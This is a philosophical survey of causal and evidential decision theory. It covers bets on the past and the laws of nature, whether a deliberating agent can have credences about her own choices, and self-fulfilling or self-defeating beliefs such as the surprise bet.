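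Kment replies to a related objection. Suppose that the agent is certain that the past and the laws give one of her options a chance of 0.9999. Since neither option is impossible, on his theory she should take both boxes. If she then becomes certain that the chance is 1, she should take one box, and the value of taking one box jumps from $500,000 to $990,000. He answers that the jump isn't mysterious once we evaluate each option on the assumption that it is open. That assumption gives her no evidence about the million when the chance is 0.9999, but almost conclusive evidence when it is 1. This explains the jump, but it gives someone who thinks that 0.9999 and 1 call for the same choice little reason to change her mind.

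### Letting context choose the counterfactuals

McNamara keeps the formula for U and the two-box answer, and traces the problem to the assumption that one rule determines the nearest world in every conversation. He borrows an example from Cian Dorr. Frank, a philosopher, has spent his career defending a deterministic law that is in fact true, and he is debating it with Nancy, who thinks the law has exceptions. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred and Frank would have spent his whole career defending a false law. Nobody in the audience would agree, because they are interested in whether the law is true and so hold that fixed when they imagine the glass of water.

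In McNamara's theory, a context makes certain questions salient, and these must have the same answers in the nearest world as in the actual world. The agent's choice must not causally influence the answers, and each answer must be compatible with every option. Robert Stalnaker has sketched a broadly similar response.

In Betting on the Laws, the salient question is whether L is true. L therefore has the same truth value in the nearest world where the scientist denies it as in the actual world, so endorsing L is worth Cr(L), and she should endorse it. In Newcomb's problem, the salient question is how much money the opaque box contains. Holding that amount fixed gives the usual argument for taking both boxes.

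Betting on the Past raises two questions. The first is whether H, the proposition about the ancient past, is true. If we hold the answer to that question fixed, Bet 1 dominates. The second is whether L is true and, if it isn't, whether H is. If we hold that answer fixed instead, neither bet dominates, because Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 wins $1 if L is true. Holding both answers fixed would produce the table with empty cells, in which some answers rule out some options. McNamara concludes that the two questions compete, and that it is indeterminate what would have happened if the agent had chosen the other bet. He therefore holds neither answer fixed and allows any world the agent considers possible to count as the nearest.

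U then equals V. Suppose the possible worlds are ranked by drawing them from an urn without replacement, with each world's chance of being next proportional to the agent's credence in it. What would happen if she took Bet 2 is what happens in the first world drawn in which she takes it. The probability that she wins in that world is her credence that she wins, conditional on taking Bet 2. So U is about +1 for Bet 2 and −1 for Bet 1, as in evidential decision theory.

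The determined-acceptance bet is simpler. "The past and the laws determine that she accepts" is incompatible with declining, and its counterpart is incompatible with accepting, so she can hold neither fixed as an answer. Since no substantive question remains, U again equals V, and she accepts the bet, which is worth +1 whatever her act-credence. The theory uses only worlds that she thinks possible, so it excludes worlds where she accepts by a small miracle.

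McNamara also replies to the charge that Betting on the Past is just Newcomb's problem again. Taking both boxes dominates in Newcomb's problem on every admissible way of choosing the nearest world, whereas Bet 1 dominates in Betting on the Past on only some of them. A causal theorist can therefore consistently take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and Bet 2 in Betting on the Past. Elga's proof doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent supposes her options in the same way in both problems.

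Elga himself had suggested letting the way of supposing vary with the context. He thought the challenge was to say exactly how it depends on the decision, particularly for problems that combine a bet on the laws with a bet on the past. As a guide, McNamara looks for the salient background facts that combine with the choice to cause the outcome. He doesn't give a full theory of which facts are salient, and he leaves indeterministic laws for later work.

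Zach Barnett asked McNamara why "is the predictor right?" couldn't be the salient question in Newcomb's problem, since holding its answer fixed favours taking one box. McNamara replies that this would require backtracking, and that in a genuine Newcomb problem the agent believes she has the power to make the prediction wrong. But suppose the predictor made her prediction by applying L to the state of the world in 1900, and tells the agent so. The contents of the box now depend on a fact that, together with L, determines the choice. The second question from Betting on the Past seems just as salient here, and if it is, U equals V and the agent should take one box. If the predictor had not disclosed her method, the agent should have taken both. A causal theorist who thinks the agent should take both boxes in each case needs a reason to ignore the second question here, and that reason must not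 also apply to Betting on the Past.

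## Whether a deliberating agent can have a credence that she will accept

The causal values of the two determined bets depend on a, the agent's credence that she will accept. Some philosophers think she has no such credence while she is still making up her mind. If they are right, it makes no sense to ask what she should do when a is 0.1, and causal decision theorists can't put a value on either bet.

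The best-known defenders of this view are Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi, whose slogan is that deliberation crowds out prediction. They deny that you can estimate how likely you are to accept a bet while you are deciding whether to accept it. Someone watching you can make that estimate, and Levi thinks you can make the same sort of estimate about what you will do next month. Spohn once doubted that you could estimate your future choices, but he later allowed it.

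Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, thinks almost anyone will find it absurd to have credences about things under her control. He considers a possible counterexample, the remark that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He thinks this remark expresses confidence that he won't face a decision in which wearing shorts would be best, rather than a credence about an act. The winter probably won't be warm, and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks to wear them. The remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to put the shorts on.

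### The weak and strong theses

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz distinguishes two theses. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent doesn't have a credence of 0 or 1 in any of her options, and the strong thesis is that she has no credence in them at all. The weak thesis has many more supporters, including Richard Jeffrey, whose evidential theory originally gave credences to acts as it did to any other proposition.

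Levi thinks the weak thesis is badly worded, because a credence of 0 need not rule anything out. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads could fail to settle at one half, even though the probability of that is 0. In Levi's version, a deliberating agent must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. She could then have a credence of 0 that she will accept a bet and still have a decision to make.

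*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests a more modest claim, that nobody can always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about her and her situation, and even if she doesn't choose at random. An agent who follows U in the determined-refusal bet may be an example, because if she comes to believe a confident forecast of her choice, she has a reason to do the opposite.

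The strong thesis has a surprisingly long reach. Suppose an event E is more likely if the agent takes option A than if she doesn't. If she has a credence in E, then her conditional credences fix a credence in A:

Cr(A) = (Cr(E) − Cr(E | not A)) / (Cr(E | A) − Cr(E | not A))

In the running bet, your credence that you would run was 0.7 given that you accepted, 0.2 given that you declined, and 0.3 overall. So your credence that you would accept was (0.3 − 0.2)/(0.7 − 0.2), or 0.2. If you can't have that credence, you can't have the overall credence of 0.3 that you will run either.

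The strong thesis has a stranger consequence for the determined-acceptance bet. If an agent is certain of determinism, her credence that the past and the laws determine her acceptance is 1 given that she accepts and 0 given that she declines. Any credence in this proposition would therefore also be a credence that she will accept. So if the strong thesis is true, then while she deliberates she can have no opinion about how likely it is that the state of the world in 10 million BC was one that leads to her acceptance, even though that state is long past and a physicist in the next room could have an opinion about it.

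### Spohn's argument from betting

Spohn and Levi both start from the idea that credences guide action, and so show up in the bets a person is willing to make. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains. If you are equally willing to buy or sell it for 45 cents, your betting rate for rain is 0.45. For ordinary events, a person's betting rate is a reasonable measure of her credence.

Spohn argues that nobody has a betting rate for her own present options. Rabinowicz illustrates the argument with numbers. An agent can do A or B, and B is worth 4 more to her than A. Someone offers her a side bet that costs 10 and pays 15 if she does A. Her net gain from the bet would be 5, which is more than the 4 she gives up by not doing B, so she should take the bet and do A. If the side bet instead costs 4 and pays 6, her net gain from it would be only 2, so she should turn it down and do B.

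Each bet costs two thirds of what it pays. If she had a betting rate for A above two thirds, she would buy both bets, and if she had one below two thirds, she would buy neither. But she has good reason to buy the first and not the second, because her reason to buy depends on the size of the net gain, not on the odds.

In an acceptance bet, the act being bet on is accepting the bet itself, so the odds matter even less. Suppose a ticket costs 99 cents and pays $1 if you buy it. Anyone who wants a cent should buy it, even someone who thought there was only one chance in a thousand that she would, so we can't infer anything about her act-credence from her purchase.

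In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) reach a similar conclusion about Frank Ramsey's 1926 theory, which defines degrees of belief by people's choices among bets. They compare the bets to a bank of switches, each of which the agent can set to "accept" or "decline". The pattern of settings reveals how confident she is about everything other than the settings themselves. A side bet on how she will set one switch only adds a reward for setting it that way, so her response shows whether she wants the reward.

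Rabinowicz objects that Spohn's argument works only if the agent is certain that she will do A once she has bet on it. Otherwise she might pay 10 for the first side bet, do B, and lose the 10. She could be certain of doing A if she were certain of her own rationality. But then she would also be certain that she won't take any option she knows to be irrational, and the weak thesis rules out that certainty. "Betting on an action is not the same as deciding to perform it," he writes. This objection doesn't apply to the acceptance bet, where betting is performing the action.

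He also considers a repaired version of the argument, in which the agent only thinks she would probably do A if she bet on it. Offering her a good side bet on A then makes A more likely, which changes the credence the bet was supposed to measure. But the repaired argument also seems to rule out credences about future acts. For example, taking a bet today that you will run tomorrow gives you a reason to run.

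One way round this is to imagine a bet that you forget as soon as you have made it, so that it can't motivate you tomorrow. That would preserve betting rates for future choices, but not for present ones, because an agent who settles the bet and the act at the same moment has no time to forget. Rabinowicz therefore concedes that a deliberating agent has no betting rates for her options, but he concludes that she can still have credences about them. This seems right. Similarly, a small cup of water has a temperature even if a warm thermometer would heat the water and give a bad reading.

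### Levi's four options

Levi combines the side bet and the original choice into a single decision. Suppose A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, and the agent can pay 9 for a ticket that pays 10 if she does A.

| | Do A | Do B |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | 7 | −5 |
| Don't buy it | 6 | 4 |

Her best option is to buy the ticket and do A. If the price rose to 10, buying the ticket and doing A would be worth 6, which is still as good as any other option. She should therefore be willing to pay up to the full prize, which gives her a betting rate of 1 for A. If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will do A.

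Levi combines this with the weak thesis. If the agent is certain that she will do A, B isn't a serious possibility for her, so it isn't one of her options. The same reasoning applies whenever one option is better than the others. An agent with credences in her options would therefore have only rational options, and the principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi thinks they must sometimes rule something out, so he denies that a deliberating agent has such credences.

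Rabinowicz replies that the table shows only that she should be willing to buy the ticket and do A together, whereas her betting rate depends on whether she would buy the ticket on its own. He compares her to a driver stuck behind a slow vehicle, who is willing to change lanes and accelerate but wouldn't accelerate if he were unsure whether he would change lanes. Likewise, an agent who is unsure whether she will do A shouldn't pay 10 for a ticket that pays at most 10.

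Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, answers that such doubts cannot arise in his case. If buying the ticket and doing A is one of the agent's options, she must be sure that choosing it would lead her to do both. She could consider the ticket on its own only if it were not up to her whether she did A, and then she wouldn't be deliberating about A. Levi has never denied that she could have a credence that she will do A in that case.

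He also thinks a deliberating agent can have such credences without being incoherent, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" because she shouldn't use them to calculate what her options are worth.

Levi seems right about the four options, but his answer weakens the argument. The agent's betting rate of 1 comes from her preference for A and her control over whether she does it. Levi accepts that, in this setting, a betting rate doesn't show how likely she thinks she is to do A, so it can't show that she has no credence about doing A. His case now depends on whether such a credence would be useful to her.

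### Buying or selling without knowing which

Rabinowicz thinks that bets might still reveal act-credences under special conditions. In what he calls a betting commitment, the agent agrees on a price for a ticket on her own act and commits to buying or selling it at that price, whichever the other party demands. Buying the ticket would give her a reason to do the act, and selling it would give her a reason not to, but she has neither reason while she has no idea which the other party will demand.

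Suppose her credence that she will do A is 0.3 and the ticket pays $10. The ticket is then worth $3 to her. If the price is $3, she expects to break even whether she buys or sells. If it is $4, she expects to lose $1 if she has to buy and gain $1 if she has to sell. For such cases, Rabinowicz borrows Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin's rule of choosing the option whose expected value is highest on the least favourable assumption. Refusing the commitment is worth $0, so she should accept it only if the price is exactly $3, and the price she accepts therefore reveals her credence.

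This requires her to have no credence about whether she will be buying or selling. If she thought the two were equally likely, her expected gains and losses would cancel out at any price, and nothing could be inferred from the price. If she suspected that she would be buying, she would have an extra reason to do A. Rabinowicz admits that such ignorance is rare and that other rules for choosing under uncertainty, including Levi's, wouldn't give this result. The method is useless in practice, but it shows that an act-credence could affect which bets someone would accept.

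### What an act-credence is for

Spohn has a simpler argument, and he told Rabinowicz that it is why the strong thesis is so intuitive. People choose the act they like most, "be its probability as it may". If credences about acts play no part in the decision, there is no reason to suppose that the decision-maker has any.

Rabinowicz gives three replies. The first is that a credence may exist even if it is useless. If you had good evidence this morning about what you would choose tonight, starting to deliberate tonight doesn't undermine it. Howard Sobel, commenting on the paper, gives an example. If someone interrupts your deliberation to ask what you think you will do, you may find that you already have an opinion, and it would be odd to say that the question created it.

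Rabinowicz's other replies describe uses for these credences. An agent can use them to decide which options are worth thinking about, because there is little point in considering an unattractive option that she will almost certainly not take. They also explain why people can't settle on a choice in cases like Death in Damascus, where leaning towards a city makes it look more dangerous. Spohn objected that these are claims about the process of deliberating, and he thinks decision theory is the wrong tool for studying that process.

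The determined bets challenge Spohn more directly, because a causal theorist has to know *a* to work out what they are worth.

This is awkward for Joyce, who defends act-credences against Levi. Liu and Price quote him as saying that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". He thinks agents avoid the fallacy as long as they don't use their credence in an act to calculate its value. But the determined-acceptance bet lets an agent reason this way indirectly. She is likely to accept, so the past and the laws probably determine that she will, so if she accepted, she would probably win. Joyce can say that her credence is evidence about the past here, and he does think agents should consider any evidence about what their acts would cause. Even so, if an agent starts out unlikely to accept, that gives her a reason not to.

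Joyce thinks act-credences instead serve to explain how deliberation leads to action. In his account, making up your mind involves becoming confident about what you will decide, and these beliefs tend to be self-fulfilling. During deliberation, a is a forecast based on the strength of your present motives. He adds that you should act on your current values only if they are consistent with your being confident that you will do what is best by them.

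That condition gives some protection against the determined-refusal bet. At a = 0.1, accepting has the higher U, but the agent is 90% confident that she will decline, and so 90% confident that she won't choose the act that looks best. Joyce would tell her not to act on that U yet. The condition doesn't help her with the determined-acceptance bet. At a = 0.1, declining has the higher U and she is 90% confident that she will decline, so the condition allows her to turn down the free dollar.

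Even philosophers who accept act-credences can disagree about how an agent should revise her other beliefs when her act-credence changes. In Joyce's version of the Murder Lesion case, 30% of people have the lesion, and 70% of those with it shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. The agent's initial credence that she will shoot is therefore 0.28. As she leans towards shooting, she can revise her other beliefs in two ways. In what Joyce calls free updating, she keeps her credence in the lesion given that she shoots fixed. In constrained updating, she keeps her credence that she will shoot given that she has the lesion fixed. Shooting and not shooting become equally good when her credence in the lesion reaches 0.5. At that point, her credence that she will shoot is 0.6 with free updating and 0.4 with constrained updating.

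Constrained updating also keeps her act-credence between 0.1 and 0.7, so she can't become certain of either option while she deliberates. Joyce prefers this method but says he has no principled argument for it. For an agent who is certain of determinism, the two methods agree about the determined bets, because each conditional credence is 0 or 1 in either direction.

### Credence gaps and the meaning of "credence"

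In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) rejects the strong thesis. People deliberate all the time, so if the thesis were true, they would often have gaps in their credences. He thinks such gaps would threaten the usual ratio formula for conditional credence and the rule that people should revise their credences by conditionalizing on new evidence. Suppose you now have a credence of one half that you will choose red wine with dinner. According to the strong thesis, you will lose this credence when you start to deliberate at seven o'clock and acquire a new one when you decide. Neither change comes from conditionalizing on evidence.

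If an agent can't have credences about her own choice, she also can't have credences about some other subjects. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, when he believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, he then can't have a credence that she will worry. He also finds it odd that onlookers could have a credence about his choice when he could not, since he usually has better evidence about it than they do.

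Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common and harmless. They describe a detective, Marple, who was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is still working out what it means. It would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she hasn't yet settled on another figure. Anyone who takes time to revise her beliefs will have gaps like this, and deliberating about what to do is one way of revising them.

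Liu and Price also give a deeper reason, taken from the philosopher Richard Moran. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you think about the weather, not your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you normally think about what would be best. In one of their examples, the owner of a bed and breakfast asks a guest each morning whether he will have toast, and whether he expects to order toast tomorrow. These are different questions, and he can answer the second by considering his habits. If she instead asks whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today, the second question repeats the first.

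However, they think the two sides disagree less than either side supposes. An agent could carry a phone that predicts her choices from her past behaviour. If the phone counts as part of her, she has credences about what she is about to do, and if it doesn't, she may not. They see the difference between Joyce and Ramsey similarly. As an agent comes round to accepting a bet, Joyce says she is gaining confidence that she will accept, and Ramsey would say she is forming an intention to accept. Joyce agrees that a deliberating agent may ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do, which is most of what Levi wanted. So much of the argument is about whether to call the agent's state a credence.

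This diagnosis works well for the acceptance bet, where nothing depends on a, but less well for the determined bets. Suppose an agent has accepted one in ten such bets in the past but now leans towards accepting, to a degree that Joyce would represent as 0.9. To calculate U for the determined-acceptance bet, a causal theorist needs to know how confident the agent should be that the past and the laws determine her acceptance. If that confidence should match her record, U is −$0.80. If it should match her present leaning, U is +$0.80. The disagreement is therefore not just about words, because whether a half-formed intention counts as a credence affects how she should weigh a claim about the distant past.

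Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* takes a position between Hájek's and Levi's. She compares two cases from Berislav Marušić. In each, you are thinking about running a marathon and there is a 30% chance that you will. In the first, the chance is 30% because you have kept only 30% of your exercise resolutions. In the second, your place depends on a lottery that you have a 30% chance of winning. A bookmaker should treat the two cases alike, but Vavova thinks you shouldn't, because you control whether you give up but not whether you win the lottery. Your record is still useful. A smoker who knows that most attempts to quit fail can arrange some support before she tries. But it would be a mistake for her to treat quitting as something that will either happen to her or not.

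This distinction fails in the determined-acceptance bet. Whether the agent accepts is up to her, like whether she keeps a resolution, while the state of the world in 10 million BC is no more up to her than the result of a lottery. But if she is certain of determinism, any evidence about one is equally evidence about the other.

### If she has no act-credence

If the strong thesis is true, a has no value. The ratio formula then gives an agent no credences conditional on accepting a bet, because it divides by her credence that she will accept. So V(accept) is undefined for all four bets. U is still +1 for the acceptance bet and −1 for the refusal bet, since neither depends on a. But U is undefined for each determined bet, because she has no credence about what the past and the laws determine.

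Spohn's solution is to stop defining conditional credences as ratios. He prefers a model devised by Peter Fishburn, in which the agent's credences in outcomes given each act are basic and she has no credences in the acts themselves. Ramsey similarly thought it evident that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without any definite degree of belief in p. For example, if you are wondering whether to touch a hot stove, you can be sure that you will get burned if you touch it, without first estimating how likely you are to touch it.

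If the agent is certain of determinism and her conditional credences are basic, the values are as follows.

| Bet | V from the ratio | V from basic credences | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance bet | undefined | +1 | +1 |
| Refusal bet | undefined | −1 | −1 |
| Determined-acceptance bet | undefined | +1 | undefined |
| Determined-refusal bet | undefined | −1 | undefined |

So the strong thesis does more harm to causal decision theory than to evidential decision theory, though it seemed to threaten the evidential theory. An evidential theorist needs only conditional credences, which she can take as basic. But a causal theorist needs to know how likely the past was to lead to acceptance, and she has no obvious way to work that out without a, the agent's credence that she will accept.

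Rabinowicz warns that an agent's other credences can imply act-credences without her noticing. If she has credences in some event given each act, and in each act given that the event does or doesn't happen, she can usually work out her credences in the acts. Levi uses this point against Newcomb's problem. The usual description of the predictor gives the probability of each choice given each prediction. To calculate V, the agent needs the probability of each prediction given each choice, which she can't get without the overall probability of each prediction. Together these probabilities fix a credence in her own choice. For example, if half the predictions are that she will take one box, and predictions of each kind are right 95% of the time, her credence that she will take one box is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05, or one half. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem isn't a proper decision problem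 and can't show a conflict between the causal theory and its rivals.

This objection does not apply to the determined bets. The agent is certain that the past and the laws determine her acceptance given that she accepts, and this certainty comes directly from her belief in determinism. The reverse credences do not require her to have a credence in accepting either. She is certain that she accepts given that the past and the laws determine it, and certain that she declines otherwise. These conditional credences imply only that her credence in accepting equals her credence that the past and the laws determine it, and neither credence needs to have a value.

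Betting on the Past remains a problem even for someone who accepts the strong thesis. Suzie can't calculate the U of either bet, because she has no credence in P. But Bet 1 still dominates Bet 2, so a causal theorist can recommend it. Levi accepts only theories that evaluate options by the credences of consequences given each option, and these give the same values as Jeffrey's theory. By that standard, Suzie should take Bet 2.

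### If she is certain that she will decline

Now suppose the agent does have an act-credence, and it is 0. V(accept) is again undefined, because the ratio that defines it is 0 divided by 0, but U has a value for every bet. For the acceptance bet, U is +1, so if she follows U she will accept and find that she was wrong about herself. For the determined-refusal bet, U is also +1, so she will again accept and be wrong about herself, but this time she loses a dollar. For the determined-acceptance bet, U is −1, so she declines. Her refusal confirms her beliefs that she would decline and that the past and the laws determined this, so she never gets evidence that she made a mistake.

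Levi holds that this agent has no choice to make, because if she is certain that she will decline, accepting isn't one of her options, even if it is in her power and she would prefer it. Rabinowicz calls this restriction controversial. Drawing on Erik Carlson, he points out that someone might be certain she won't do something only because she is certain she won't think about it, while believing that she would do it if she thought about it. It is hard to see why she couldn't start thinking about it.

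In some models of deliberation, she cannot change her mind about an act once her credence in it is 0. One rule that Joyce gives as an example multiplies the credence in each act by the act's U and divides by the credence-weighted average U of all the acts. The rule works only with positive values, and adding $2 to every payoff in the acceptance bet makes accepting worth 3 and declining worth 2. If a starts at 0.1, the average is 2.1, and a rises to 0.1 × 3/2.1, or about 0.14. Over repeated rounds, it approaches 1. But if a starts at 0, it stays at 0, however much better accepting is. Joyce therefore requires that deliberation never suddenly reduce the credence in an inferior act to 0, since that would remove the act from further consideration.

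Evidential theorists face a similar difficulty in the 5 and 10 problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants only money. It is certain that it will take the $5. If conditional credences are ratios of unconditional ones, the agent's credences conditional on taking the $10 are undefined, so nothing prevents it from expecting to get $0 in that case. With that expectation, it takes the $5, and its certainty turns out to be justified. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes the $10, because doing so would bring $10 whatever the agent expected to do.

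The mistake disappears if the agent gives any positive credence, even one in a million, to taking the $10. It gets $10 in every case in which it takes the $10, so V is 10. One remedy is to give every option a tiny positive credence and use the value that V approaches as that credence shrinks towards 0. Game theorists similarly suppose that players' hands sometimes tremble, so that every move has some chance of happening. Another remedy is to have the agent take any option that it is certain it won't take, so that it can't consistently be certain of declining anything. This enforces the weak thesis, but it is risky, because an agent that somehow became certain it would decline the refusal bet would have to accept it and lose a dollar.

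Tiny credences can lead an agent to choose badly when it faces more than one choice. Suppose an agent first chooses between getting nothing and going on, and if it goes on, it chooses between 50 cents and $1. It makes the second choice in advance. Among the very unlikely cases, planning to take $1 may happen to be correlated with choosing nothing at the first step. The agent would then expect less from planning to take $1 than from planning to take 50 cents, and could choose 50 cents even though it is certain that it will go on.

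Taking conditional credences as basic is another way to deal with an option that has zero credence. Given that the agent accepts the acceptance bet, she is certain that she accepts, so she is certain to win. The determined-acceptance bet needs an extra assumption. She is certain of determinism and certain that she will decline, so she is also certain that the past and the laws determine her refusal. To suppose that she accepts, she has to give up something. The rules of probability allow her to keep determinism and suppose a different past, in which case she wins and V is +1. They also allow her to keep the past and suppose that the laws didn't determine her choice, in which case she loses and V is −1.

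A tiny credence that she will accept doesn't settle what she should do either. Suppose this credence is one in a million, and a share k of it goes to cases in which the past and the laws determine her acceptance. V is then 2k − 1, and if k is fixed, V stays the same as the credence shrinks towards 0. She should accept if she thinks an unexpected acceptance would be an ordinary event with ordinary causes, since k is then 1, but decline if she thinks it could happen only through a break in determinism, since k is then 0.

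## Propositions that cannot rationally be believed before acceptance

An agent can have good reason to accept a bet on a proposition that she has no good reason to believe beforehand. Sometimes the evidence for the proposition won't exist until she accepts, although she might still be right if she believed it earlier. In other cases, believing the proposition would make it false.

### When the evidence comes with acceptance

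Suppose an agent has turned down nine in ten bets, and someone now offers her the acceptance bet. Her record suggests that she will decline. If she accepts, she will have conclusive evidence that the bet's proposition is true, but she doesn't have that evidence yet.

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone may believe something before having evidence for it. *The Ethics of Belief*, by the Victorian mathematician W. K. Clifford, describes a shipowner who persuades himself that his ship is seaworthy and sends it to sea, where it sinks with everyone on board. As *Is it ever ok to believe something without sufficient evidence?* explains, Clifford blames him for believing without sufficient evidence and holds that it is wrong to believe anything that way. William James disagreed. In a passage reprinted in *Self-Verifying Beliefs*, he imagines being stuck in the Alps, where the only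 way out is a terrible leap. He has never made such a leap and has no evidence that he can. Confidence would steady his feet. But if he has just read Clifford and thinks it sinful to rely on an unverified assumption, he will hesitate and jump only once he is trembling with exhaustion.

James's case is strong for the leap, where his confidence helps him get across, but it doesn't carry over to the acceptance bet, which pays anyone who accepts it, whatever she believed beforehand. The leap is more like a "foresight bet", which wins if you accept it and, just before accepting, believed that you would. An agent who accepts this bet wins a dollar if she had the belief and loses a dollar if she didn't, so an agent who lacks the belief has something to gain from acquiring it first.

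The philosopher David Velleman thinks people form beliefs of this kind all the time. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that Velleman takes an intention to be a self-fulfilling belief, in which you believe that you will do something as a result of having that very belief. You can therefore sometimes affirm either of two incompatible propositions and be right about whichever one you affirm, which Velleman calls epistemic freedom. According to *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, he uses it to explain why people feel free when they deliberate. On his view, deciding to accept the acceptance bet is the same as coming to believe, with justification, that you will accept it.

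Antill (2018), in *Epistemic freedom revisited*, objects that Velleman conflates two aims, acquiring a true belief and believing what is true. Suppose a billionaire credibly promises you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. You know that whether you believed you would be a millionaire or believed you wouldn't, your belief would be true. But this doesn't establish whether you will be a millionaire, which is the question your belief is supposed to answer. Antill concludes that if belief aims at settling such questions, you are neither permitted nor able to choose between the two beliefs for the sake of the money.

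One reply is that Antill's restriction has no clear purpose. Reaber argues in *Rational Feedback* that it can't promote truth, accuracy, reliability or calibration, since a self-fulfilling belief can fully meet all of these standards. He also points out that everyone has to explain how people come to know what they will do when they make a decision. The belief seems to form at the same time as the decision, so it is awkward to treat it as a response to evidence.

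Reaber's King's Advisor case makes deciding and believing seem hard to distinguish. Each morning, the king of Mars studies your mind and executes a prisoner with a probability equal to your credence that the prisoner will die. At first, you probably couldn't make your credence follow your wishes. But after many mornings, you might start to see yourself as deciding the prisoner's fate as you read his file. Reaber doesn't settle whether you would then be choosing what to believe.

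In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Tal and Silva consider the rule that you may believe a proposition only if your evidence supports it and you are in a position to know it. This rule has odd results when a proposition is true if and only if you believe it. If your evidence is evenly balanced, you must suspend judgement. But you can then see that you don't believe the proposition and that it is therefore false, so you should disbelieve it. In the billionaire's case, this reasoning would lose you a million dollars. Tal and Silva consider requiring only that you be in a position to know the proposition. That would permit the belief, but they find drawbacks in each way of spelling out the revised rule.

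An agent who faces the foresight bet doesn't have to settle this dispute. If she can't accept until noon, she can resolve now to accept then. If she usually keeps her resolutions, her resolution is ordinary evidence that she will accept, and a belief based on that evidence wins her the bet. In a similar example from Reaber, you get yourself to believe that you will soon be watching channel seven by deciding to press "7" on the remote.

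Often the agent doesn't need a resolution. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi 2026) describes "happy cases", in which you predict that you will do what you have strong reason to do. An agent who sees that the acceptance bet offers a free dollar, and who knows that she likes free dollars, has evidence that she will accept despite her record. She gets this evidence by thinking about the bet, before she accepts it.

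### When belief makes the proposition false

The surprise bet is the foresight bet with one change. You win if you accept it and, just before accepting, you did *not* believe that you would. As usual, the bet pays $1 if you win and costs $1 if you lose.

Nobody can rationally believe, before accepting the surprise bet, that she will win it by accepting. The bet's proposition is that she accepts and didn't believe she would. If she believed the whole proposition, she would believe that she accepts, and that would make the second part false. Suppose that belief is credence above 0.9, and that she always knows her own credences. If her act-credence a is 0.9 or lower, she is certain that she doesn't believe she will accept, so her credence in the proposition is a. If a is above 0.9, she is certain that she does believe it, so her credence in the proposition is 0. Her credence in the proposition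 is therefore at most 0.9, which is too low for belief.

Even so, an agent who is sure she lacks the belief should accept. Given that she accepts, she is certain to win, so V is +1. She would also win if she were to accept, so U is +1.

The two theories can disagree if she is unsure what she believed. Suppose a brain scanner recorded a moment ago whether she believed that she would accept, and the bet depends on that record. Her credence that the scanner found the belief is 0.3, but it is 0.8 given that she accepts, because she thinks that people who accept usually expected to. Accepting can't change the record, so U is 0.7 − 0.3, or +$0.40. V uses the conditional credence, so it is 0.2 − 0.8, or −$0.60. If an agent knows what she believed, the theories agree, and the only problem is how she can accept without expecting to.

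Philosophers have studied propositions like this one since G. E. Moore pointed out that it is odd to say "It is raining but I do not believe it". The sentence may well be true, and it isn't odd for other people to say the same thing about you. Sorensen (1982), in *Moore's Problem and the Prediction Paradox*, connected Moore's problem with a puzzle about announcements such as a teacher's promise of a surprise exam. He later introduced the term "epistemic blindspot". Dodd (2017), in *Hope, knowledge, and blindspots*, defines a blindspot for a person at a time as a consistent proposition that she can't know at that time.

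The surprise bet's proposition is a blindspot for the agent until she accepts. An onlooker who knows her habits and present beliefs can know it all along. Once she has accepted without expecting to, she can know it too, because she can remember what she believed a moment earlier. But she can't know it in time to base her decision on it.

She can even have excellent evidence for a proposition that she can't rationally believe. Suppose a friend who knows her well tells her, truthfully, "You are going to accept, though you don't believe it yet." When she hears this, her evidence supports the surprise bet's proposition. But if she then believes the first half, the second half becomes false, which costs her the dollar. Earl Conee, whose work Tal and Silva discuss, describes such a proposition as evident but "rationally unacceptable". In his example, Galileo considers the sentence "I do not believe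 this sentence". Galileo knows that the sentence is true as long as he doesn't believe it. Conee thinks he should still withhold judgement, because believing the sentence would make it false.

Withholding judgement about a peculiar sentence is easy, but it is harder when money is at stake. Suppose the agent's confidence that she will accept, a, starts at 0.3, and she calculates that accepting is worth a dollar. She knows that she usually does what she has good reason to do, so she becomes more confident that she will accept. Under the rule used earlier, she adds a tenth of the value of accepting to a in each round. After six rounds a is 0.9, and accepting still looks worth a dollar. The next round takes a to 1. She is now certain that she will accept, and if she does, she loses. Her reasoning was sound at every step until it made her certain, because accepting was worth a dollar only while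 she was less confident.

With smaller steps, her credence that she will accept would rise just past 0.9, where accepting becomes a losing choice, and then fall back, which is another case of decision instability. An agent who decides all at once, and who first believes that she will accept at the moment she accepts, wins the dollar. So the bet favors the kind of deliberator Levi describes, who does not predict her own choice, and can put at a disadvantage the kind Joyce describes, who makes up her mind by growing confident of what she will do.

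### Gaifman's rule against circular reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, proposes a general rule about such reasoning. In his first case, Adam can take one box and get $10, or two boxes and get $20. Mr. Z., whom Adam trusts completely, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally. Taking one box seems irrational, so Adam considers doing that. But taking one box to get the bonus would be rational, so he wouldn't get it. The same goes for taking two boxes in the hope of the bonus. Whichever he chooses, he will wish he had chosen the other.

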